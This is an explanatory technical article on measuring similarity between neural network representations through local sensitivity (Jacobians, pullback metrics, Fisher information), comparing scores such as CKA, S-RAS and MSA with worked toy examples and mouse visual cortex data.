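# Perturbation choice and agreement between neural representations

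## Comparing networks by their responses to small changes

An artificial or biological neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a pattern of activity. This pattern is a list of numbers, one for each unit in a layer or each neuron in a recording. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience compare these patterns to measure how similarly two networks process the same inputs. The networks might be two image classifiers with different designs, two copies of one design trained from different random starting weights, or a vision model and a mouse's visual cortex. Researchers usually present the same set of inputs to both networks and score how well the two sets of activity patterns correspond.

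Two networks that respond similarly to a thousand photographs, and so get a high score, may still respond differently when one photograph is altered slightly, for example by brightening a corner or sharpening an edge. The alteration may change activity more in one network than in the other, and the alterations that change one network's activity the most may not be the ones that most change the other's.

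A layer of a network defines a function f that maps an input x to the layer's activity f(x). *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) treats a representation as this whole function, as we do here. A score that compares networks by their activity on a set of photographs depends on the values of f at those photographs, while a network's response to small changes in a photograph depends on the derivatives of f.

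### Scores built from activity patterns

The common scores need only a table of activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey more than thirty of them. One of the best known is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. Write X for the first network's table and Y for the second's, over the same n inputs, and subtract from each column its average. In the linear form,

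CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly a unit in one network varies together with a unit in the other across the inputs. The same CKA score can also be computed by comparing inputs. Each network has an n-by-n table of similarities between inputs, where the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their activity patterns. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' tables, with each table treated as a single vector. A score of 1 means that the tables are identical up to a scale factor, so inputs with similar patterns in one network have correspondingly similar patterns in the other. A score of 0 means that no unit in one network has any linear correlation with any unit in the other over those inputs.

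Rotating one network's activity space, or multiplying all its activity by a constant, leaves CKA unchanged. CKA is designed this way because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary and can differ between training runs. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a score should not also ignore every invertible linear transformation, because it then cannot, barring degenerate cases, tell apart any two representations that have at least as many units as there are inputs.

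Two measures related to CKA are also common. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how much a network's responses differ for each pair of stimuli, then correlates these differences across two networks. As the review *Representational geometry* explains, this removes the need to decide which neuron corresponds to which unit. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains between two sets of activity patterns after one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible.

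All three scores use only the values of f on a finite list of inputs, as Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) point out in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*. These inputs tend to be natural images that are rather far apart, which is why Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, call such scores measures of global geometry. Measuring local geometry, the behaviour of f close to a single image, requires derivatives.

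### The Jacobian and the pullback metric

Take a toy network with two inputs and two outputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁² + x₂, x₁ + x₂²).

At the input (1, 1), the output is (2, 2), and a small rise in the first input raises the first output at twice the rate and the second output at the same rate. A small rise in the second input raises the first output at the same rate and the second output at twice the rate. The Jacobian J is the table of these four rates, with a row for each output and a column for each input, so its rows here are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying J by a small change v in the input gives the predicted change in the output. For v = (0.01, 0), the predicted change is (0.02, 0.01) and the true change is (0.0201, 0.01).

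To get the size of the response, square the length of the predicted change:

‖f(x + v) − f(x)‖² ≈ ‖Jv‖² = (Jv)ᵀ(Jv) = vᵀ(JᵀJ)v.

The matrix in the middle, G = JᵀJ, is the pullback metric, a term from geometry. G pulls the ordinary distance in activity space back to the input space, so the length of a change in the input becomes the length of the response to it. In the toy network, G has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). If both inputs rise by 0.01, the output moves about three times as far as the input. If one rises by 0.01 and the other falls by 0.01, the output moves only about as far as the input.

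We can picture G by plotting, around the point (1, 1), every change v that produces a response of one fixed size. These changes form a tilted ellipse. It is narrow along the diagonal where both inputs rise together, because a small step in that direction is enough to produce the response, and three times as wide along the other diagonal. With more inputs, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, which extends infinitely in any direction where a change has no first-order effect.

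G is expressed in the coordinates of the input, so two networks with different numbers of units have pullback metrics of the same size, and comparing them doesn't require aligning the activity spaces first. Rotating the activity, or bending it without stretching, leaves G unchanged. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino give the example of a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll, which have identical distances along the surface although Procrustes or CKA would score them as dissimilar. Pullback metrics can also be used with inputs other than images. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) applies them to the input embeddings of language models, the vectors that represent pieces of text.

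All of this relies on the first-order approximation, and how small a change must be for it to hold has to be measured. In *Beyond Local Linearity*, Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026) added random changes of increasing size to images and divided the average squared response by the value that G predicts. In trained image encoders, this ratio began near 1, rose to a peak, and then fell. Encoders with random weights showed no such peak. Training a network to resist adversarial changes (small alterations computed to cause errors) moved the peak to changes 10 to 30 times larger, mostly because it cut the predicted response by a factor of about 2,000. So G is accurate only for small changes, and how small they must be differs between networks. When networks are compared using changes of one fixed size, G may therefore be accurate for some of them and not for others.

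### Adding noise

The pullback metric gives equal weight to all changes in activity of the same size. But neurons in a brain respond differently each time the same stimulus appears, so a shift in the average response is good evidence that the input has changed only if it is large relative to that variation. The standard remedy is to model the response r to an input x as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean f(x) and covariance Σ. The covariance records how much each neuron varies and how much neurons vary together. In the simplest version, Σ is the same for all inputs.

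The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the probability of a response depends on the input. By definition it is the average, over responses, of the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by its own transpose. For Gaussian noise the log-probability of r is

−½ (r − f(x))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − f(x)) + constant,

and its gradient with respect to x is JᵀΣ⁻¹(r − f(x)). The average of (r − f(x))(r − f(x))ᵀ is Σ itself, so the Fisher matrix comes to

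I = JᵀΣ⁻¹ · Σ · Σ⁻¹J = JᵀΣ⁻¹J.

This matrix is the pullback metric with a correction that gives less weight to movement in noisy directions of activity space. If all units have independent noise of the same variance σ², it reduces to G/σ².

The same matrix answers a question about detection. Imagine an ideal observer, one that knows f and Σ and makes the best possible use of the activity, who has to tell the original input x from the changed input x + v. The two inputs produce two Gaussian clouds of responses with the same spread and different centres. The discriminability d′ ("d-prime", from signal detection theory) is the distance between the centres in units of the noise:

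d′² = (f(x + v) − f(x))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x + v) − f(x)) ≈ vᵀJᵀΣ⁻¹Jv.

If an observer receives one response to the original input and one to the changed input, and must say which is which, the observer is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% when d′ = 0, 76% when d′ = 1, and 92% when d′ = 2.

Correlated noise can change the results considerably. The example below compares independent noise with noise that has a correlation of 0.8 between the toy network's two outputs. Each output has a noise variance of 0.0005, and both input changes have length 0.01.

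| Change to the input | Length of the response | d′, independent noise | d′, correlated noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both inputs rise | 0.03 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| One rises, the other falls | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The correlated noise mostly pushes both outputs up or down together, as the first change does, so that change becomes harder to detect. The noise adds little to the difference between the outputs, so the second change becomes easier to detect. The ellipse of equally detectable changes is now a circle, even though f is the same.

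Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, found the harmful kind of correlation in real recordings. They recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of mice watching drifting stripes. Only the direction of drift varied, so J has a single column and the Fisher matrix is a single number. Shuffling the trials separately for each neuron, which removes the correlations but keeps each neuron's own variability, significantly increased the information about drift direction across their datasets. In one session, the best linear readout of the unshuffled activity would have distinguished directions about 15 degrees apart on 80% of trials.

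Most artificial networks have no noise of this kind, so Feather and colleagues assume independent Gaussian noise at the output of each model, and the Fisher matrix is then the pullback metric again. The absolute value of d′ depends on the noise level the researcher picked, but the ratio of the d′ values for two changes does not, so networks can be compared by these ratios.

### Too many directions to test

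For a network with two inputs, three well-chosen changes determine G completely. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so G for that single image has about 11 billion distinct entries. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) note in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* that the Fisher matrix is generally too large to store, but that multiplying it by any single change is easy.

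Testing a living observer is harder still. Berardino and colleagues used 120 trials to find how strong a single distortion must be for a person to detect it. Each trial showed two images for one second each, with a half-second blank between them. At that rate, changing every coordinate of one image in turn would take a single viewer more than 500 days of continuous testing, and would give only the diagonal of the matrix.

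More computing power would help with the artificial networks, but only up to a point. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, reduces the image to 2,048 features in its last layer before classification. At least 148,480 independent directions in the image therefore have no first-order effect on those features. Many of the remaining directions look like faint static and don't correspond to any change in objects or lighting. An average that weights every direction equally treats them all as equally important, which is a strange choice for most purposes.

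A researcher therefore has to choose which changes to test, and that choice can determine whether two networks appear to agree. A second toy network, g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁² − x₂, x₂² − x₁), has a pullback metric at (1, 1) with rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5). Changing either input alone produces a squared response of 5 times the squared change in both networks, so a researcher who ran only this test would report perfect agreement. But when both inputs are raised by the same amount, the squared response of the first network is nine times that of the second.

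## How a perturbation family decides which evidence counts

The two toy networks agreed when only one input changed and differed ninefold when both rose together. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani include the choice of test in the definition of a comparison. Before comparing two networks, a researcher fixes five things: coordinates for the input (ψ), a subspace of directions in those coordinates (P), weights on those directions (C), a noise model (Σ), and a distribution of inputs to average over (ν). The first three make up the perturbation family, but the noise model and the input distribution can change the result just as much.

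### Coordinates and directions

The coordinates describe an input by a list s of q numbers, and the function ψ turns that list back into the input. A grating, which is a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes, needs three numbers: the orientation of the stripes, their spatial frequency (how many fit into one degree of the visual field) and their phase (where they sit). ψ turns these three numbers into an image and the network f turns the image into activity, so the function under study is h(s) = f(ψ(s)). By the chain rule, its Jacobian is

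J_h(s) = J_f(ψ(s)) · J_ψ(s).

Each column of J_ψ describes how the image changes as one grating variable increases. The columns span a subspace of at most 3 dimensions in the 150,528-dimensional space of 224-by-224 colour images, and the comparison excludes the network's response to changes outside that subspace. To study pixels directly, a researcher sets ψ(s) = s.

The matrix P further restricts the allowed changes to s → s + Pz, where the k columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors and z is any list of k numbers. For a family that varies only orientation and phase, the columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the comparison leaves out sensitivity to spatial frequency.

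The evidence that a perturbation family excludes can be the most important. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) describes 200 directions in pixel space, shared by many images, along which the boundary between an image classifier's categories curves strongly. The classifier was much more robust to noise perpendicular to these directions than to noise within them. Someone whose P excluded these directions would have concluded that the network was robust.

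### From one change to an average over many

For one input s and one change z, the activity moves by about J_h(s)Pz. The squared discriminability is therefore

d′² ≈ zᵀM(s)z, where M(s) = PᵀJ_h(s)ᵀΣ⁻¹J_h(s)P.

M(s) is the Fisher matrix in the chosen coordinates, cut down to k rows and k columns. Thequantity zᵀM(s)z is the sum of the terms zᵢzⱼMᵢⱼ, which equals Tr(zzᵀM(s)), where the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

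Now draw z at random, independently of s. Averaging replaces each product zᵢzⱼ by its mean, and the table of these means is C = E[zzᵀ]. Averaging over the inputs as well gives

E[d′²] = Tr(CF), where F = E[M(s)].

F is the sensitivity operator, and Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani call Tr(CF) the task value. If the noise is independent across units and has variance 1 in each, F is the average pullback metric over the family.

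The diagonal of C holds the average squared size of the change in each direction, and the other entries show which directions tend to change together. C contains no other information about the distribution of z. For example, a family that always uses changes of size 1 has the same C as one that uses changes of size 10 in 1% of trials and no change in the rest. The first-order formula gives both families the same average d′², but a network may respond to the large changes quite differently from what the formula predicts.

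C also ignores the sign of a change, which can matter when changes are finite in size. In the first toy network, raising the first input by 0.1 produces a squared response of 0.0541, and lowering it by 0.1 produces 0.0461. The prediction is 0.05 for both. If rises and falls are equally common, the errors nearly cancel, and the average is 0.0501. Szymkowiak and colleagues show that this holds generally, because the leading error flips sign when the change is reversed and so vanishes from an average over all directions. A family with only rises has the same C as a balanced family but keeps the error.

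The noise model also discards any information carried by changes in the noise, because Σ is the same for every input. For Gaussian responses, *The effect of neural adaptation of population coding accuracy* (2011) splits the Fisher information into two terms, one from changes in the average response and one from changes in the noise. The second term is zero when the noise doesn't depend on the stimulus. If a small change in the image made neurons' responses more variable without changing their averages, an ideal observer could detect it from many neurons, but the sensitivity computed from F would be zero.

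Fixed noise also gives equal weight to equal slopes, which isn't right for neurons whose noise grows with their activity. For a neuron with Poisson spiking, whose variance equals its average spike count, the Fisher information is the squared slope of the response divided by that count (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021, *Neural tuning and representational geometry*). A slope of 2 spikes per degree gives 1 unit of information when the neuron fires 4 spikes on average, and a quarter of a unit when it fires 16. With fixed noise of variance 1, the same slope gives 4 units in both cases.

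In *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold*, Ding, Lee and colleagues (2023) recorded the responses of salamander ganglion cells (the retina's output neurons) to natural images, fitted a noisy convolutional network to them, and estimated a separate noise covariance for each stimulus. The most discriminable change in the image often moved the cells' activity along the direction in which that activity was noisiest. Leaving out the noise would therefore exaggerate the cells' sensitivity to those changes.

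Ding and colleagues also found that the most discriminable change varied greatly across stimuli, and averaging over ν hides this variation. Suppose one network responds only to orientation in half of the gratings and only to phase in the other half, and a second network does the reverse. If the sensitivities are equally strong, the two networks have the same F, even though they respond to different features of every grating.

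### A worked example

The toy networks are simpler to describe if we replace their two inputs with the sum and difference of those inputs, each divided by √2 to keep lengths unchanged, and do the same with the outputs. At the input (1, 1), the first network's Jacobian is then diag(3, 1), the matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the second network's is diag(1, 3). With unit noise and this one input, the sensitivity operators are diag(9, 1) and diag(1, 9).

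The table gives the task value Tr(CF) for three choices of C, each with a total weight of 1. In the last column, the first network has a noise variance of 9 in the sum of its outputs and 1 in their difference.

| Changes that count | First network, unit noise | Second network, unit noise | First network, unequal noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum only, C = diag(1, 0) | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference only, C = diag(0, 1) | 1 | 9 | 1 |
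| Both equally, C = diag(½, ½) | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Depending on the weights, the first network is nine times as sensitive as the second, a ninth as sensitive, or equally sensitive. The unequal noise acts like the correlated noise in the earlier example. The first network's operator becomes the identity matrix, and its advantage for the sum disappears. If the second network had the opposite noise, with variances of 1 and 9, its operator would also be the identity, and the two networks would agree under every weighting even though f and g are unchanged.

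### What the operator contains

Once the coordinates, subspace, noise and inputs are fixed, F determines the task value Tr(CF) for every possible C. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani prove the converse, that these values determine F, so F contains no information beyond them.

Suppose two networks have the same task value for every allowed C, meaning every table that can arise as an average of zzᵀ. If D is the difference between their operators, then Tr(CD) = 0 for every such C. The aim is to show that every entry of D is zero.

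1. Pick any vector v and always use the change z = v. Then C = vvᵀ, which is allowed, and Tr(CD) = vᵀDv = 0.
2. Let v change direction i by 1 and nothing else. Then vᵀDv is the diagonal entry Dᵢᵢ, which must be zero.
3. Let v change directions i and j by 1 each. Then vᵀDv = Dᵢᵢ + Dⱼⱼ + 2Dᵢⱼ, because D is symmetric. The first two terms are zero, so Dᵢⱼ is zero as well.

So D = 0 and the two operators are identical. The proof uses only k(k + 1)/2 different tests, which is 3 for the toy networks, 6 for the three grating variables, and 528 for a family with 32 directions. One test isn't enough, because both networks score 5 when the weights are equal (last row of the table).

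The result concerns the average of d′², which does not determine how often an observer would be right. A network with d′ = 1 for every input has an average d′² of 1, and so does a network with d′ = 2 for a quarter of the inputs and 0 for the rest. But an ideal observer choosing between two responses would be right 76% of the time with the first and 61% with the second.

F also doesn't depend on how the researcher draws axes inside the subspace. Replace P by PQ, where Q rotates the k directions among themselves. The operator becomes QᵀFQ, and the same set of changes now has the weights QᵀCQ. Since QQᵀ is the identity,

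Tr(QᵀCQ · QᵀFQ) = Tr(CF).

The first toy network is an example of this. Its operator has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) when written in terms of the original inputs, and is diag(9, 1) when written in terms of their sum and difference. Both forms give the same answer for the same set of changes.

Choosing a different subspace can change whether a comparison separates two networks. "First input only" and "sum only" are both one-dimensional families within the same plane, but only "sum only" separates the two networks here. Their results aren't estimates of the same underlying similarity, so averaging them wouldn't give a more accurate one.

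### Gain, shape and units

With unit noise, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani define a network's gain as Tr(F)/k, its average squared sensitivity per direction, and its shape as F/Tr(F), the share of the total in each direction. Both toy networks have a gain of 5, but their shapes are diag(0.9, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 0.9), so they differ only in shape. Doubling every output of the first network would raise its gain to 20 and leave its shape unchanged.

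Separating gain from shape is useful because gain can change for uninteresting reasons that don't affect the shape. In an artificial network, doubling the assumed noise variance halves F. In a brain recording with independent noise, the Fisher information adds across neurons, so recording twice as many similar neurons doubles it.

In a one-dimensional family, however, shape cannot distinguish between networks that respond. F is then a single positive number, and dividing it by itself always gives 1. In a larger family, shape can distinguish networks only through tests that weight some directions more than others, because equal weights on all directions give every network a shape-only task value of 1/k.

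Both quantities depend on the units of the coordinates. For a single coordinate, Kriegeskorte and Wei state that the square root of the Fisher information times the size of a small step is the same in any units. If the unit is ten times larger, the same step is a tenth as many units, and the Fisher information is 100 times larger.

In Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani's mouse data, the choice of units affects how much each stimulus parameter contributes to the trace of F. They measured orientation in radians, spatial frequency in octaves (doublings) and phase in the dataset's own units, without rescaling any of them. According to Allen SWDB's *Visual Stimuli*, a guide to the recordings, phases of 0 and 0.5 are 180° apart, so one unit is a full cycle. Measuring phase in radians instead would have made its diagonal entry in F about 39 times smaller. If a population were equally sensitive to orientation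 and phase, with both measured in radians, phase would account for half of its trace. With phase in cycles, that share would be 97.5%.

Changing the units can even make two networks' equal gains unequal. If we measure the difference direction of the toy networks in a unit ten times larger, their operators become diag(9, 100) and diag(1, 900), and their gains become 54.5 and 450.5. *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same objection to the norm of the Jacobian, a common measure of a network's overall sensitivity.

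Some comparisons avoid the problem because they don't depend on the units. In the toy example, the first network is still nine times as sensitive as the second to the sum and a ninth as sensitive to the difference. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino use the general version of these ratios, the generalised eigenvalues λ that solve F₁v = λF₂v, which stay the same when the coordinates change. S-RAS, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani's similarity score, also builds on them. Another option is to compare the determinants of the toy operators, which stay equal to each other, both 9 before the change of units and both 900 after it. This property is well known to statisticians who design experiments. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that a design chosen to maximise the determinant of the Fisher matrix remains the best one after any invertible linear change of parameters.

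For operators averaged over inputs, this protection covers only linear changes of coordinates. Switching from cycles per degree to octaves is not linear, because an octave spans more cycles per degree at a high frequency than at a low one. The switch multiplies the squared slope at 0.16 cycles per degree by a factor 16 times larger than at 0.04. This changes each grating's weight in the average, and therefore the ratios between two networks' operators.

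### Pixels, deformations and gratings

A researcher has to pick a subspace even when using pixel directions, which seem the most neutral choice. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani use random directions in one family. In another they use the principal components of the images, which are the directions in which the dataset varies most. They weight all directions equally in both families, so the principal components determine which changes are allowed but not how often each occurs.

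A third option is to take the directions from a network's own Jacobian. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) does this for networks that predict brain-scan responses to images, using the eigenvectors of JᵀJ to find the pixel changes that most affect the predicted responses. This efficiently finds changes that matter to one model, but comparing two models using only those changes may miss ones that matter only to the other.

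Smooth deformations shift the contents of an image slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani used 36 sine-wave patterns to displace pixels either horizontally or vertically, which gave 72 deformations. They measured how these altered 500 training images and kept up to 64 combinations that accounted for most of the variation. The same deformation changes different pixels in each image, and hardly changes a patch of plain sky. A fixed subspace of deformations therefore produces a different subspace of pixel changes for each image, so ψ has to be defined separately around every image.

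Training affects how much the choice between pixel noise and deformations matters. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) compared random smooth deformations with random pixel noise of the same size, and divided each network's squared response to the deformations by its squared response to the noise. In untrained networks the ratio was about 1. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 in the leading image classifiers of the time. A simple fully connected network instead became relatively more sensitive to deformations. Two networks could therefore respond about equally to pixel noise but very differently to deformations.

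Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the ratio had a correlation of 0.97 with the error rate on new images. Sensitivity to deformations alone did not correlate strongly with performance, so the comparison between two families was more informative here than the result for one. Petrini and colleagues had to use displacements of about one pixel, because the result for much smaller ones, and therefore the derivative for deformations, depends partly on how the software fills in values between pixels.

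Experimental variables such as orientation are the easiest to interpret, and neuroscientists already describe visual neurons in these terms. They are also the narrowest choice. The mouse comparison uses the Allen Brain Observatory's *Visual Coding* dataset, whose 120 gratings combine 6 orientations, 5 spatial frequencies and 4 phases. The gratings don't vary in contrast, so two brain areas could respond very differently to a fainter grating and still have the same F.

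The spacing of the gratings also limits which changes count as small. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani estimate each slope from the neighbouring gratings on either side, which are 60° apart for orientation (a third of the full range) and half a cycle apart for phase. If a neuron's response rises and falls once per cycle as a sine wave, the estimated slope is 64% of the true slope, so the neuron's contribution to the phase entry of F is only about 41% of its true value. If the response rises and falls twice per cycle, the two neighbouring gratings produce the same activity, so the estimated sensitivity to phase is zero.

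## From many local sensitivities to one similarity score

Once a researcher chooses a perturbation family with k directions, each network has a k-by-k sensitivity matrix at every input. Two networks and 1,024 images give 2,048 matrices, which a similarity score has to reduce to one number. The researcher can average each network's matrices over the images and compare the two averages, or compare the networks at each image and average the results. Both methods require a distance between two matrices.

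### Distances built from ratios

The difference between the two matrices depends on the units, as gain does. The toy networks' operators for the sum and difference of their inputs, diag(9, 1) and diag(1, 9), differ by diag(8, −8). Measuring the second coordinate in a unit ten times larger changes this difference to diag(8, −800).

Ratios don't have this problem. For two positive numbers x and y, |log(y/x)| is the same in any unit, and it treats a ninefold increase and a ninefold decrease as equally large. *Differential geometry with extreme eigenvalues in the positive semidefinite cone* (2023) describes the affine-invariant distance as an extension of this formula to matrices. It combines the k generalised eigenvalues of F₁v = λF₂v, each of which is the first network's average squared sensitivity along a direction v divided by the second's:

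d(F₁, F₂) = √((log λ₁)² + … + (log λₖ)²).

For the toy networks the ratios are 9 and 1/9, so d = √2 · log 9, or about 3.11.

*Leveraging Optimal Transport via Projections on Subspaces for Machine Learning Applications* (2023) justifies this distance by its invariance to any invertible linear change of coordinates. The proof is short. A change of coordinates A turns each operator F into AᵀFA. If F₁v = λF₂v, then the vector w = A⁻¹v satisfies

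(AᵀF₁A)w = AᵀF₁v = λAᵀF₂v = λ(AᵀF₂A)w,

so the ratios are the same as before.

A simpler alternative, the log-Euclidean distance, takes the matrix logarithm of each operator and then subtracts. It is never larger than the affine-invariant distance, and the two are equal when the matrices commute. In terms of their original inputs, one toy operator has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and the other has rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5). These commute, so both distances are 3.11. Measuring the first input in a unit ten times larger lowers the log-Euclidean distance to 1.27 but leaves the affine-invariant distance at 3.11.

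### Averaging first

The Spectral Riemannian Alignment Score, or S-RAS, which Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani proposed in May 2026, compares averages. It takes four steps:

1. For each network, average the k-by-k matrices over the inputs to get F.
2. Add ε · Tr(F)/k to every diagonal entry of F, where ε is a small constant.
3. Compute the affine-invariant distance d between the two results.
4. Divide d by √k and take exp(−d/√k) as the score.

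Dividing by √k turns the root of a sum into a root mean square, so the score is one over the typical ratio between the two networks' squared sensitivities. If every λ is c or 1/c, with c at least 1, the score is exactly 1/c. The toy networks therefore score 1/9, or about 0.11. A score of 0.5 means squared sensitivities typically differ by a factor of 2, and response lengths by a factor of about 1.4.

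A single S-RAS value doesn't separate gain from shape. Doubling every output of a network multiplies its operator by 4, so the original and doubled networks score 0.25 against each other. Two networks also score 0.25 if one is four times as sensitive as the other in half the directions and a quarter as sensitive in the rest. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani therefore also compute a score from shape alone, which is 1 for the original and doubled networks.

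Shape depends on the units, so measuring the toy networks' second coordinate in a unit ten times larger lowers their shape-only score from 0.11 to about 0.05. Dividing by the geometric mean of the eigenvalues instead of the trace would avoid this, because a change of units multiplies that mean by the same factor in both networks.

### The added term

The second step adds a small multiple of the identity to F because some networks don't respond at all to some directions. F then has an eigenvalue of zero, and the logarithm of the corresponding ratio is infinite. *O(n)-invariant Riemannian metrics on SPD matrices* (2021) describes the affine-invariant metric as sending such matrices to infinity. The added term makes every logarithm finite. Scaling it by the trace keeps its relative size the same when a network's gain changes.

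The constant ε determines how much the score drops when one network doesn't respond to a direction. Suppose two networks have the same sensitivity in 31 of 32 directions, and one of them doesn't respond to the last. Their similarity score is 0.20 with ε = 10⁻⁴, the value that Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani used for layer matching in image networks, and 0.09 with ε = 10⁻⁶, the value they used for the mouse data. Scores from the two settings are therefore not directly comparable if some directions have almost no effect on one of the networks.

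If two networks have equal gains, a direction that affects neither counts as agreement, because the added term is the same for both and λ is 1. Adding 30 such directions to the toy networks' family would raise their score from 0.11 to 0.58 without changing their responses. A family with many inert directions can therefore make networks look alike.

The added term also makes the score depend slightly on the units, because it adds the same amount to every diagonal entry, whatever that entry measures. With ε = 10⁻⁴, measuring the toy networks' second coordinate in a unit ten times larger barely changes their score, but a unit a hundred times larger raises it to 0.20, because the term added to the second network's smaller entry is then 4.5 times that entry.

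### Comparing first

Metric similarity analysis (MSA), which Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino introduced in March 2026 and later revised, compares the two networks' pullback metrics at each input. Its distance between two metrics is the spectral ratio,

d_SR = 1 − √(λmin/λmax),

where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest generalised eigenvalues. The square root converts ratios of squared responses into ratios of lengths. For the toy networks at the input (1, 1), the first network's response is at most three times as long as the second's and at least a third as long. Dividing a third by three gives a similarity of 1/9, the same value as S-RAS.

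MSA then averages d_SR over an input manifold, a continuous set of inputs such as gratings of every orientation and phase. Each region of the manifold counts in proportion to its volume, so researchers must choose how to measure distances between inputs. They compute the average either from a grid of weighted points or from inputs sampled uniformly by volume. The result lies between 0 and 1 and obeys the triangle inequality, so researchers can use it to cluster networks or place them on a map.

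Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prefer the spectral ratio to the affine-invariant distance because it is bounded, although they add that an affine-invariant version of MSA would be easy to define. S-RAS is also bounded, because its last step is an exponential, but a bound is more useful in MSA because MSA averages distances over inputs. If one network hardly responds to some change at a single input, the affine-invariant distance at that input can be large enough to dominate the average, while the spectral ratio there is at most 1.

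Multiplying one network's metric by a constant scales every λ equally, so λmin/λmax doesn't change. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino consider this a natural requirement, because rescaling all of a network's activity shouldn't affect its similarity to another network. MSA also allows the constant to differ at each input, which is harder to defend for every purpose. If a second network is identical to the first except that it responds a hundred times more weakly to every change in half of the images, MSA gives the pair a similarity of 1. On a one-dimensional manifold there is only one λ at each input, so any two networks that respond have a similarity of 1.

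The spectral ratio also depends only on the two extreme eigenvalues. Suppose that, in a family of 32 directions, one network is nine times as sensitive as the other in one direction, a ninth as sensitive in another, and equally sensitive in the remaining 30. The spectral-ratio similarity is 0.11, the same as if the network were nine times as sensitive in half of the directions and a ninth as sensitive in the other half. S-RAS gives 0.58 in the first case and 0.11 in the second.

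Because of this dependence on extremes, errors in the Jacobian matter most when a network barely responds to changes in some direction. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove a bound on the resulting error in MSA. The bound grows with the ratio between a network's strongest and weakest responses to changes of equal size, averaged over inputs. If the error in each Jacobian is at most 1% of the network's strongest response and the ratio is 2 for both networks, the error in MSA is at most 0.08. If the ratio is instead 50, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because MSA is a distance that can't exceed 1.

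### What cancels in an average

Suppose network f has the metric diag(1.9, 0.1) on one image and diag(0.1, 1.9) on another, and network g has the same two metrics with the images swapped. Each network's average metric is diag(1, 1), so S-RAS is 1. But on each image the generalised eigenvalues are 19 and 1/19, so the spectral-ratio distance is 1 − 1/19, or about 0.95, and the MSA similarity is 0.05. Applying the affine-invariant distance to each image separately also gives a similarity of 0.05. The scores therefore disagree because S-RAS averages over images before comparing the networks and MSA averages afterwards, not because they use different distances.

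Conversely, S-RAS can be low even when the two networks' metrics match up to scale on every image. Suppose f has the metric diag(19, 1) on the first image and diag(0.1, 1.9) on the second, while g has diag(1.9, 0.1) and diag(1, 19). On each image the two metrics differ only by a factor of 10, so the MSA similarity is 1. But the averages are diag(9.55, 1.45) for f and diag(1.45, 9.55) for g, and S-RAS is 0.15. Averaging the matrices gives more weight to the images on which a network is more sensitive, which here is the first image for f and the second for g.

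The table shows the similarity for every combination of order and distance. In its last three rows, the difference between the networks is the same on every image.

| Difference between the networks | Average first, affine-invariant (S-RAS) | Average first, spectral ratio | Compare first, affine-invariant | Compare first, spectral ratio (MSA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metrics swapped between two images | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
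| Metrics ten times larger on opposite images | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Every output of one network doubled | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Ninefold difference in 2 of 32 directions | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Ninefold difference in all 32 directions | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

S-RAS and MSA differ in both choices, so when they disagree about two networks, we can't tell from the scores alone which choice is responsible. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani added the third combination to their layer-matching experiment, which lets us vary one choice at a time.

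They average first mainly because F determines the average d′² for every weighting of the directions, and differences that cancel across images don't affect that average. They acknowledge that the method misses the changes that matter most for an individual image. Finding out whether two networks respond to the same features of each photograph requires comparing them image by image.

Averaging first also takes much less memory and computation. The layer-matching experiment used 1,024 images and 10 networks with 8 layers each. With 768 directions and 32-bit numbers, the 80 averaged operators take up about 189 megabytes. Storing a separate matrix for every image would take about 193 gigabytes, and comparing every pair of layers would require solving nearly 3 million eigenvalue problems instead of 2,880. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani stopped at 256 directions for the image-by-image methods.

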